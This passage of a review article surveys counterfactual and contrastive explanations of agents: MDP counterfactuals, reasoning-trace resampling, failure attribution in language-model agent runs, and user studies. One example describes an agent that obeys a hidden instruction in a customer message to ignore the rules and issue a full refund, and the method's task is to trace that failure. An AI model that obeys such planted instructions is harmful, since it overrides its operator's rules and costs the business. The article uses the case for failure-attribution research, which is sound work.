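then the other outcome could not have occurred with the same luck. Leaving the coin changes neither probability, so both ratios are 1 and the robot still slips. If the robot had crossed safely without grips, it would also have crossed safely with them, because grips make a safe crossing more likely.

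The search allows at most *k* changed actions. Let *h*(*s*, *r*, *c*) be the highest average reward obtainable over the last *r* steps from state *s* with *c* changes left. If *a* is the action the agent actually took at that step, then

*h*(*s*, *r*, *c*) = max{ *R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*\*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *h*(*s*′, *r* − 1, *c*), max over *a*′ ≠ *a* of [ *R*(*s*, *a*′) + Σ *P*\*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*′) *h*(*s*′, *r* − 1, *c* − 1) ] }.

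*P*\* is the same-luck probability, and the sums run over the next states *s*′. The first option keeps the actual action, and the second uses up one change. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. Its running time grows with *n*²*mTk* for *n* states, *m* actions, *T* steps and *k* changes. This product is only 16,500 for 5 states, 11 actions, 20 steps and 3 changes.

The result is a policy rather than a fixed list of changes, because the observed run narrows down the noise but doesn't fully determine it. Each run sampled from this policy gives an individual explanation. Tsirtsis and colleagues prove only that the policy is best on average, although they describe it as optimal for every way the noise could have turned out.

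### Therapy sessions in hindsight

Tsirtsis and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 500 simulated runs of 20 steps, with 20 states and 10 actions. The alternative runs were better on average than the observed ones, and the improvement grew with *k*. The algorithm can always leave every action unchanged, so the alternatives were very unlikely to be worse on average. More random transitions increased the relative improvement but also produced many more distinct explanations, which would be harder to present to a user.

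The second test used records of 73 patients who had cognitive behavioural therapy for depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, the action was the theme of each weekly session, and lower severity earned a higher reward. Changing the themes of up to three sessions improved the average outcome by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients. Tsirtsis and colleagues take this to mean that most therapists had chosen almost optimally. It could also mean that a five-level score and a session theme leave out most of what affects a patient's recovery, so changing themes in the model could make little difference.

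For one patient, the improvement was 9.5%. The explanations replaced some sessions on cognitive restructuring, which teaches patients to question negative thoughts, with behavioural activation, which gets them to do more activities they find rewarding. The changes were most consistent around the time the patient began to get worse. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the original trial found the changes sensible, because restructuring is hard when symptoms are severe. Her opinion supports the advice in general, but nobody can check whether this patient would have done better.

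### Data do not settle what would have happened

Even unlimited data would not settle such questions, because the robot can never make the same crossing both with and without grips. Suppose we have watched it cross the ice so often that we know its chance of slipping is exactly 20% without grips and 5% with them. These figures fit the mechanism described above, in which the grips only prevent falls. They also fit a mechanism in which the grips prevent every fall that would have happened without them but cause new ones, perhaps by catching in cracks. If the robot slipped without grips, the chance that it would also have slipped with them is 25% under the first mechanism and 0% under the second, and any value in between is also consistent with the data.

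*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that this problem affects counterfactuals about categorical outcomes in general, not only those from the Gumbel-max model. One could defend the assumption of counterfactual stability, which rules out falls caused by the grips and so makes the answer 25%. Ruling out such falls may be reasonable, but that claim about grips and ice has to come from knowledge of the task.

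In *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025) instead calculate the range of answers across all causal models that fit the data. Without further assumptions, this range is often too wide to be useful, and uncertainty accumulates over a long run. They therefore assume stability and monotonicity. Under monotonicity, seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and failing to see an outcome that was possible cannot make it more likely.

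In a toy example, a system in state 0 could have moved to states 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it moved to state 1. The question is what would have happened if the system had started in state 1 instead, which normally leads to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6.

| Method | Probability of state 0 | Probability of state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All causal models that fit the data | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
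| Gumbel-max | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Stability and monotonicity | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The Gumbel-max model makes state 2 more likely than usual, even though the system could have moved there in the actual run but did not. Under monotonicity, neither state can become more likely than usual, and since their probabilities must add up to 1, both keep their usual values. Lally and colleagues then look for the policy with the best worst case over the remaining range. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the bounds to cases where the transition probabilities are also uncertain.

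The objection is weaker when the luck comes from a computer's random number generator, because one can save the random numbers, change an action and run the program again. This gives a definite answer, although it can depend on incidental details of the program, such as the order in which it lists the possible outcomes.

### Causes inside the agent's calculation

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of luck by building a causal model of the calculation that produces an agent's policy. The fact it explains is an action rather than the outcome of a run. The method looks for inputs to the calculation whose actual values caused the action. These inputs include the features of the state, the rewards and the transition probabilities. The model uses the planner's own equations, so they don't have to be estimated from data.

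This lets one framework produce several kinds of explanation. In the earlier example of two worlds with one policy, an explanation based on the policy alone could include only the marker, while one based on a causal model of the full calculation could also include the chance of slipping in world A or the value of the parcel in world B. Nashed and colleagues note that earlier methods usually use only one kind of input, such as state features or rewards.

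Their algorithm, MeanRESP, scores how responsible each input is. It works with several definitions of cause and responsibility and can approximate the scores when an exact calculation would take too long. Nashed and colleagues criticise SHAP for scoring inputs one at a time and missing the effect of changing several together. This matters in the battery example because, with the smaller battery, only a joint change makes a difference.

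The framework is most useful when the agent has an explicit model of its task. A neural network trained by reward does not store rewards and transitions in a form people can read and change, so for such an agent the method is mostly limited to the network's inputs. The framework also explains decisions using the planner's model, even if that model is wrong.

### Where a language model's answer was decided

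A language model that writes out its reasoning also makes a sequence of decisions, with each token as an action and the text so far as the state. Contrasting the options for a single next token can therefore miss the point at which the model settled on its answer. In an example from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a model has to find how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits take four binary digits each, which makes 20. In its 13th sentence, it starts converting the number to decimal instead, which gives 419,430 and eventually the correct answer, 19.

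If someone asks why the last line contains "19" rather than "20", a contrast at that token would probably point to an earlier line where the model had already written 19. That explanation would be true but unhelpful, because the key decision was to convert the number.

To find such points, Bogdan and colleagues sample new continuations from each sentence of the reasoning:

1. Keep the text up to and including the sentence, generate 100 continuations and record the final answers.
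2. Remove the sentence, generate 100 continuations from the same place and record the answers again.
3. From the second set, keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning. Otherwise the model may simply have written the same thing in other words.
4. Measure how far the two distributions of answers differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Suppose that with the sentence, 80% of the continuations answer 19, that without it 30% do, and that all the others answer 20. The divergence is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58. Because the divergence combines the differences for every answer, it does not show which answer the sentence favoured. To contrast 19 with 20, one could use the difference in the share of 19, which is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. This is much like the δ of Jacovi and colleagues.

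The method samples new futures, but it avoids the mistake in the coin example because it compares two distributions. A sentence with no influence should score about zero, however lucky or unlucky the original text was.

Bogdan and colleagues applied it to DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B on 10 mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they used one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the answer more than those that recalled facts or did calculations.

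An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately, had given a different result, with calculations mattering most. But an earlier plan may already have made a calculation inevitable. The older method also failed to show the importance of the 13th sentence in the example, because the model could not yet answer correctly at that point.

Twenty solutions are a small sample, and the support from other methods is modest. Bogdan and colleagues also measured one sentence's effect on another by blocking the model's attention to the first sentence. These measurements correlated positively with the resampling results in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Some disagreement is reasonable, because resampling measures a sentence's total effect and blocking attention is meant to isolate its direct effect.

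Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully deal with cases where several lines of reasoning would each lead to the same result. As with the 9-move battery, removing one line of reasoning may leave the result unchanged. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines the related problem that models often restate a removed idea a few sentences later. Its revised measure uses only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

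### The same text from a changed model

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) holds the randomness fixed instead. It treats the choice of each token as a Gumbel-max step, with a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Given an existing text, the method samples noise values that could have produced it, then runs a changed model with the same values. The result is the text the changed model would have written in place of the original.

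They used this to check whether techniques for editing models have side effects. One edit made GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. Others moved koalas to New Zealand, steered a model's internal representations, or trained it to follow instructions. The researchers took the openings of 500 Wikipedia sentences and generated up to 25 more tokens for each. Most of these sentences were unrelated to the edits, so a precise edit should have left the resulting texts unchanged. The Louvre and koala edits were the most precise, but even they changed the texts by an edit distance of 10% to 15%.

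For 75 texts that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details also changed. In one text, the Louvre's founding date changed from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became a pope.

Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such changes to side effects of the edit or to associations between places and other facts, and they note that small differences build up as the model generates text. Some of the later differences could also come from the method itself. It ties the noise to positions in the text, so one extra token shifts every later token onto noise that originally went with a different part of the sentence.

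*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies fixed noise to a language model that acts in an environment, to estimate what would have happened if the user had worded the request differently. This requires modeling the environment as well as the text, so errors in predicting the consequences of actions carry over into the estimate.

### Feature scores and transcripts of agent runs

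Developers of language-model agents mostly want to know which step made a run fail. Chaduvula and colleagues compared feature scores with labels based on the transcript. They found that the scores could not identify which requirement was violated in a particular run. To produce the labels, the language model GPT-5 read each transcript without knowing whether the run had succeeded and marked six kinds of fault.

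On the airline benchmark, the agent lost track of the task's state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. The 49% reduction in the probability of success given in the abstract is relative. The absolute difference is 36 percentage points.

The paper reports 28 successes and 22 failures in only 50 runs, but its percentages fit 31 and 19. The comparison is also weaker than it appears, because the feature scores explained a simple model that predicted success from GPT-5's own six labels. Neither approach tested whether a fault caused a failure. An agent may lose track more often on hard tasks, which it would have failed anyway.

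*Bridge Evidence* (2026) compares single-step and multi-step measures more directly. It deletes one of the ten documents that a search agent sees at some step and reruns the search from there. It finds that a document's usefulness at a single step does not predict its effect on the whole search. The paper attributes everything the agent then does differently to the missing document, but this is correct only if the rerun repeats the agent's random choices.

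Human judgements of the faulty step are uncertain too. On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs with human labels, early models that read the transcript scored around 14% at best. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the benchmark's cases and found the labels uncertain in 14. In 9 of these, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. The low scores are therefore partly due to cases that have no single right answer. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) adds that a method can predict which steps people would mark as faulty without measuring how much those steps affected the result.

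### Changing a step and running the agent again

An alternative is to change the suspected step and see whether the outcome changes. Ma and colleagues edit an agent's plan or instructions and rerun the task from that point. The edits turned 18% and 28% of failures into successes on two sets of tasks, and 49% on a third with a different agent system. They also found that several changes could each repair the same run.

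In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) tried three small corrections at each step of failed runs and repaired 555 of 1,299 runs (42.7%). In most of the repaired runs, only one or two steps had a correction that repaired the run. But they reran the steps only for programming tasks, which account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, a model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. A successful correction also doesn't prove that the original step was wrong, because the replacement may supply information that makes up for an earlier mistake.

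*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) replaces a step with the agent's own alternatives instead of a correction. In one example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. The method resamples the agent's choice at one step, lets the agent continue from there, and repeats this many times. If the bad outcome becomes less common, the step had an effect.

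Redrawing the decision at an irrelevant early step gives the agent another chance to make the important decision later, so the irrelevant step seems to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still has a clear effect on the outcome. For failures that require two mistakes together, Shah uses Shapley values, which gave 0.44 and 0.45 to the two responsible steps in one test. All the tests used simulated systems with known causes.

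Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, compares new and fixed luck on a four-step system. The second step retrieves a 0 or a 1, and the fourth copies it correctly 90% of the time. The outcome is the average of these two values, while the first and third steps have no effect. In a run with an outcome of 1, redrawing each step changes the expected outcome as follows:

| Step | New luck afterwards | Same luck afterwards |
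|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 (retrieves the value) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 (no effect) | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 (copies the value) | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When the random events are redrawn, the first step looks exactly as important as the second. Holding them fixed removes the false effects, but an effect of zero does not prove that a step was irrelevant. In the one run in ten where the fourth step reverses the value, changing the retrieved value raises one half of the outcome and lowers the other half by the same amount, so the second step's effect is also zero.

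In 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule always chose the fourth step, but in 52 of them the second step had the largest effect when luck was held fixed. Mahale does not regard either answer as wrong. Shah's rule finds the step where the outcome became inevitable, while comparing effects under fixed luck finds the action that made the most difference. An explanation should therefore make clear which of the two it identifies.

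Both approaches need to restore the agent's situation accurately before changing anything. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this on 24 saved states from an agent benchmark in which tools sometimes failed at random. It replaced the language model with a fixed set of actions, so that any differences had to come from the restored state. Copies restored from the same saved state always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

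The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, all 24 states matched the original run. They recommend that anyone who blames a failure on an agent's history rerun the agent with that history changed, and report how closely an unchanged rerun matches the original. An exact match may be impossible with a language model on a company's servers, because its output can vary even on settings meant to remove randomness. One then has to compare many reruns with the change to many without it.

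## Whether contrasts help people

An accurate contrast is worth producing only if people want it or it helps them do something better. The usual argument for contrasts is that people naturally ask contrastive questions. Buçinca and colleagues also cite research in which clinicians wanted an AI system to compare its suggestions with the existing standard of care. But people can like an explanation without being able to predict what an agent will do next, and being able to predict an agent does not guarantee better decisions. Most studies measure only one or two of preference, prediction and decision quality.

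### Learning from a predicted foil

The largest experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues, is about single decisions. Its 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor and group activities. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including its moderate intensity and group classes. The contrastive explanation compares pilates with resistance training, which many people would choose for Natalie. Resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

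To write such an explanation without asking, the researchers had to predict which exercise a person would have in mind:

1. They collected laypeople's unassisted choices for other fictional characters.
2. They trained a linear model on these choices to predict which of two exercises a layperson would pick. Its weights reflect how much people care about intensity, goals and preferences.
3. The foil is the exercise that scores highest under these weights, leaving out the one the AI recommends.
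4. A second set of weights, learned from an expert's rankings, shows where the recommendation is better than the foil and where it is worse.
5. GPT-4 turns these differences into text.

For step 4, let *g*_c(*x*, *y*) measure how well exercise *y* suits person *x* in respect *c*, and let *w*_c be the expert's weight for that respect. The difference is

*w*_c *g*_c(*x*, fact) − *w*_c *g*_c(*x*, foil).

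Anything with a difference of zero drops out of the explanation, much as it would under Lipton's difference condition.

Participants did 5 tasks alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of help, then 5 more alone. The table shows the share of correct answers, adjusted for how well people did on the first 5 tasks.

| Help during the 14 tasks | Correct with help | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
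| None | 31% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 57% | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 56% | 47% |

People who had seen explanations with the predicted foil later did significantly better on their own than people who had seen ordinary explanations (47% against 39%). The two groups were about equally accurate while they had help.

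Contrasts did not make people more cautious about bad advice either. The AI was wrong on 4 of the 14 tasks, and participants followed its wrong recommendations 54% to 59% of the time, with no significant difference between contrastive and ordinary explanations. On those 4 tasks, people with AI help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it.

The design gave contrasts little chance to help here. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the wrong exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose, and the foil was their next most likely wrong choice. So the explanation compared two wrong answers. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing foils that are better than the recommendation.

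The participants were crowdworkers doing one kind of task, and the final test came straight after the training, so we don't know how long the improvement lasts. The researchers also excluded people who scored below 20%, but only from the groups with AI help. This may exaggerate those groups' gains over the group without help, though it should matter less when comparing kinds of explanation. The benefit also varied between people. Among those who saw predicted foils, participants who scored high on a questionnaire about openness to other viewpoints got 52% right afterwards, and those who scored low got 42%.

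### Who should choose the foil

By default, foil trees use the model's second most likely class as the contrast. Buçinca and colleagues object that a person may not consider this alternative, even if the model scores it close to the recommendation. If the model ranked swimming second for Natalie, a contrast with swimming would not help someone who was thinking of resistance training.

This is a sensible objection, but the experiment didn't include the model's second choice as a foil. The nearest comparison is with a random foil, and the predicted foil's advantage over it (47% against 41%) fell just short of statistical significance. Most of the seven exercises suit a character in some respect, so even a random one was usually worth considering. A random medical treatment would often be absurd, so a good prediction might matter more in medicine.

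Asking people for their own choice identifies the right foil for certain. Yet people who answered first and then saw a contrast with their answer did not learn significantly more than those who got ordinary explanations, possibly because they saw fewer contrasts. Anyone who already agreed with the AI got an ordinary explanation. They also felt less competent and less free in their choices than people who saw a predicted foil. But these people had to commit to an answer before they got help. Someone who sees a recommendation first and then asks "why not resistance training?" also names a foil, and may not mind the answer.

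Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, shows what can go wrong when a system picks the foil. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent chooses its actions from a tree of goals and conditions. A full explanation lists the goals, conditions and preferences that led to an action, while a contrastive explanation includes only those that help distinguish the action from the foil.

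In one scenario, a rescue drone has agreed to guide a first responder, but its battery is low, so it flies towards a charging station. The foil for flying there was charging the battery, so the contrastive explanation was that the drone was not yet at the station. This explanation leaves out the low battery because that is a reason for both actions. Participants tended to prefer the full explanation, which mentions the battery. They were probably wondering why the drone wasn't guiding the responder, which the low battery explains.

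Winikoff suggests a similar mismatch in a scenario where a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The foil was flipping the pancake by throwing it, which participants may never have considered, and the contrast left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil. That seems right whenever someone is there to ask. If the explanation has to come before any question, a prediction based on people's own choices is probably a better guess at the foil than the model's second choice, although these studies do not compare the two directly.

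For a sequence of actions, naming one alternative action may not be enough, because someone still has to decide what follows it. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) offers a practical compromise for ships that avoid collisions automatically. The foil starts from a property that sailors use to describe manoeuvres, such as "turn to port" or "slow down". The system then finds the manoeuvre with that property that has the lowest total cost, so the comparison is with a complete plan that is the best version of what the user had in mind. In the study, however, the researchers chose the properties for each scenario.

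### What people prefer

In their early work on foil policies, van der Waa and colleagues ran a pilot survey with 82 participants. The survey used a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. Participants saw pairs of example explanations, chose the one in each pair that better helped them understand the agent, and said which properties had guided their choices. They favoured explanations of the agent's policy over explanations of a single action, and explanations with plenty of information over those with little.

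The researchers warn that the task may have been too simple for a fair comparison. The best next move was usually obvious, so an explanation of that move alone may have seemed trivial. The survey also provides little evidence about contrasts. Some of the examples were contrastive, but the follow-up question covered only length, amount of information, actions or strategies, and short-term or distant consequences. If anything, the preference for more information counts against leaving things out.

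Winikoff asked 104 people whether they preferred full or contrastive explanations. They preferred contrastive ones in two scenarios, full ones in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where they preferred the contrastive explanation, a robot mixed pancake batter by hand. The contrastive explanation was that it had no mixer. The full one added that it wanted to make pancake mix and pancakes, which anyone watching would already know.

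The same people rated their trust in the pancake robot and the rescue drone after seeing full explanations, contrastive ones or none. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median ratings for the two systems were 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, and 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones. Both differences were statistically significant. Without any explanation, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5, which did not differ significantly from the ratings with either kind of explanation. In two scenarios, people with full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people with none. The advantage of contrastive explanations may therefore be that they avoid the harm done by long ones.

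The full explanations may also have lost trust because two of them mistakenly mentioned guiding a first responder, when the drone was supposed to deliver supplies. Both systems always acted sensibly, so the study can't show whether contrasts help people notice when a system doesn't act sensibly.

### Predicting what the agent will do

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested whether contrasts help people predict an agent's actions. Participants saw a position in a maze and a decision tree that described the agent's policy, and had to work out its next move. A complete tree gave an action at every leaf. In a contrastive tree, some leaves showed only that the agent would do the same as Alice. Participants had memorised Alice's policy beforehand, which was to move up in the lower half of the maze, move down in the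 upper half, and stay put if blocked.

A contrastive tree can be smaller or larger than a complete one. If the agent differs from Alice in only one corner of the maze, the contrastive tree can describe that corner and refer to Alice for the rest. But if the agent always moves up, a complete tree needs only one leaf, ignoring obstacles, while a contrastive tree needs two because the agent agrees with Alice in the lower half of the maze but not in the upper half. The researchers therefore tested every combination of sizes, with 4 or 5 leaves in small trees and 9 or 10 in large ones.

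| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Significantly faster | Rated significantly easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | neither | complete |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | complete | complete |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | complete | neither |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | neither | neither |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, but their direction fits the other results. Complete trees did better on speed or difficulty whenever they were the same size as contrastive trees or smaller, and contrastive trees matched them only when they were about half as large. People probably lost time with contrastive trees because they had to read the tree and then apply Alice's policy. Forgetting the policy can't be the main reason, since 98% of participants recalled it correctly halfway through.

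Contrastive explanations could still help people more than complete ones when the complete explanation is too large to use. Narayanan and colleagues kept every tree small enough to fit on a screen. In a simulation with 1,000 random goal trees, Winikoff found that the median contrastive explanation stopped growing once full explanations had more than about ten parts. These studies did not test whether this helps people when the policy is very large.

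Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees. The policies were random rules with no purpose, and the trees gave no reasons for any action. The experiment shows that describing a policy by its differences from another is often inefficient, but it does not test answers to "why this rather than that?"

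Madumal and colleagues got a more favourable result for explanations that do give reasons. Their 120 participants watched five short clips of an agent playing StarCraft II and could ask why it did or didn't do something. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned nothing.

People who saw the causal explanations scored 10.90 out of 16 on average. Those whose explanations only named the variables an action was likely to increase scored 8.97, and those with no explanations scored 8.53. The averages barely changed when "I don't know" counted as wrong, so people with causal explanations made roughly 5.5 correct predictions out of eight, compared with 4.2 for people with no explanations. Participants also rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than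 the ones about relevant variables. Ratings for understanding were not significantly higher, even though people with causal explanations predicted better, and trust did not differ significantly.

These two studies tested different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about contrasts. Narayanan and colleagues described the same policies in both formats and left the explanation on the screen, so they measured how easily people could look up an answer. Madumal and colleagues compared causal explanations with less informative ones, and measured what people remembered and could apply to new clips. Their participants could ask "why?" as well as "why not?", so the causal information may have helped whether or not it came as a contrast.

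*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) leaves the same question open. For "why not?" questions, participants saw a map on which agents had failed to do a task and the conditions the agents had not met, then predicted what would happen on a second map. They predicted better and gave higher ratings than with an earlier method, but the earlier method did not show how the agents depended on one another, and this extra information may account for the whole improvement.

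Studies that change only the foil are rarer. Yin and Neubig's test with GPT-2 is one, and there the foil helped people only slightly.

### Working out an agent's priorities

*Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) tested whether contrasts help people understand what an agent is trying to achieve, rather than what it will do next. Its method, Contrastive Highlights, shows on video what would follow the agent's chosen action and its second-best one. The paper reports studies with 90 and 50 participants. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) gives a fuller account, with 115 and 49 participants. The designs match, and 27 of the 115 participants were in an extra control group, so the two papers probably describe the same experiments and the second is not independent confirmation.

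The agents were cars on a simulated highway. Each had learned from a different mix of rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw four scenes for each car and judged which of two rewards influenced its driving more, or whether both influenced it equally. Random guessing among the three answers would be correct about a third of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
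|---|---|---|
| Only a summary of the agent's behaviour | 31% | not tested |
| Videos of both futures | 42% | 40% |
| Bars showing the expected value of each reward | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than either part in both studies, but it also included bars for the foil, which neither part had alone. People who saw only the bars got them just for the chosen action. With both sets, participants could compare the two actions reward by reward, as Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed. Some of the improvement may come from this comparison rather than from the videos. A group that saw both sets of bars without videos would have tested that.

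The method has the same weakness as the example of the robot that turns back from the icy route. When Amitai and colleagues chose scenes where the agent's estimates strongly favoured one action, the car usually returned to its original path after the foil action, and the two videos looked almost identical. So they instead chose scenes where the two futures still had different values seven steps later. They suggest that a later version could force a sequence of different actions.

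People's preferences did not match how well they did. In the second study, 57% of participants ranked the videos alone first, although these led to the fewest correct answers. The combination led to the most correct answers, but 53% ranked it last. One participant called it too confusing. Satisfaction and confidence ratings did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation. Buçinca and colleagues likewise found no correlation between how competent people felt and how much they had learned. Surveys of preferences can therefore help predict whether people will use an explanation, but they are a poor substitute for testing whether it works.

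### Deciding whether to step in

There is much less evidence on whether contrasts help people who supervise an agent decide when to overrule it. Winikoff describes an earlier study of automated driving by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations. They did make people better at working out who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

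Jose and colleagues studied a task closer to real supervision. Four experienced ship's officers viewed four simulated encounters and accepted or declined the manoeuvres that the system proposed. Their responses suggest that contrasts helped them understand the system's objectives, especially when several ships were involved. Contrasts could also increase their workload, so the researchers recommend showing them on request or only in certain situations. The study is useful for design ideas, but four participants are too few to measure whether contrasts help officers accept more good manoeuvres and reject more bad ones.

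The way these explanations select their content could make bad manoeuvres harder to reject. The system adds up several costs, such as collision risk, breaches of the rules at sea and deviation from the planned course, but reports only the one on which its manoeuvre beats the foil by the most. Suppose its manoeuvre scores 5 points better on collision risk and 4 points worse on the rules. The explanation would mention only the collision risk. If the system had predicted the other ship's course wrongly, the 5 points could be wrong, and the officer would not learn from the explanation that the foil complied better with the rules. The explanations in the exercise experiment did mention the foil's advantages, and people still followed wrong advice more than half the time. An officer deciding whether to intervene needs at least to see those advantages.
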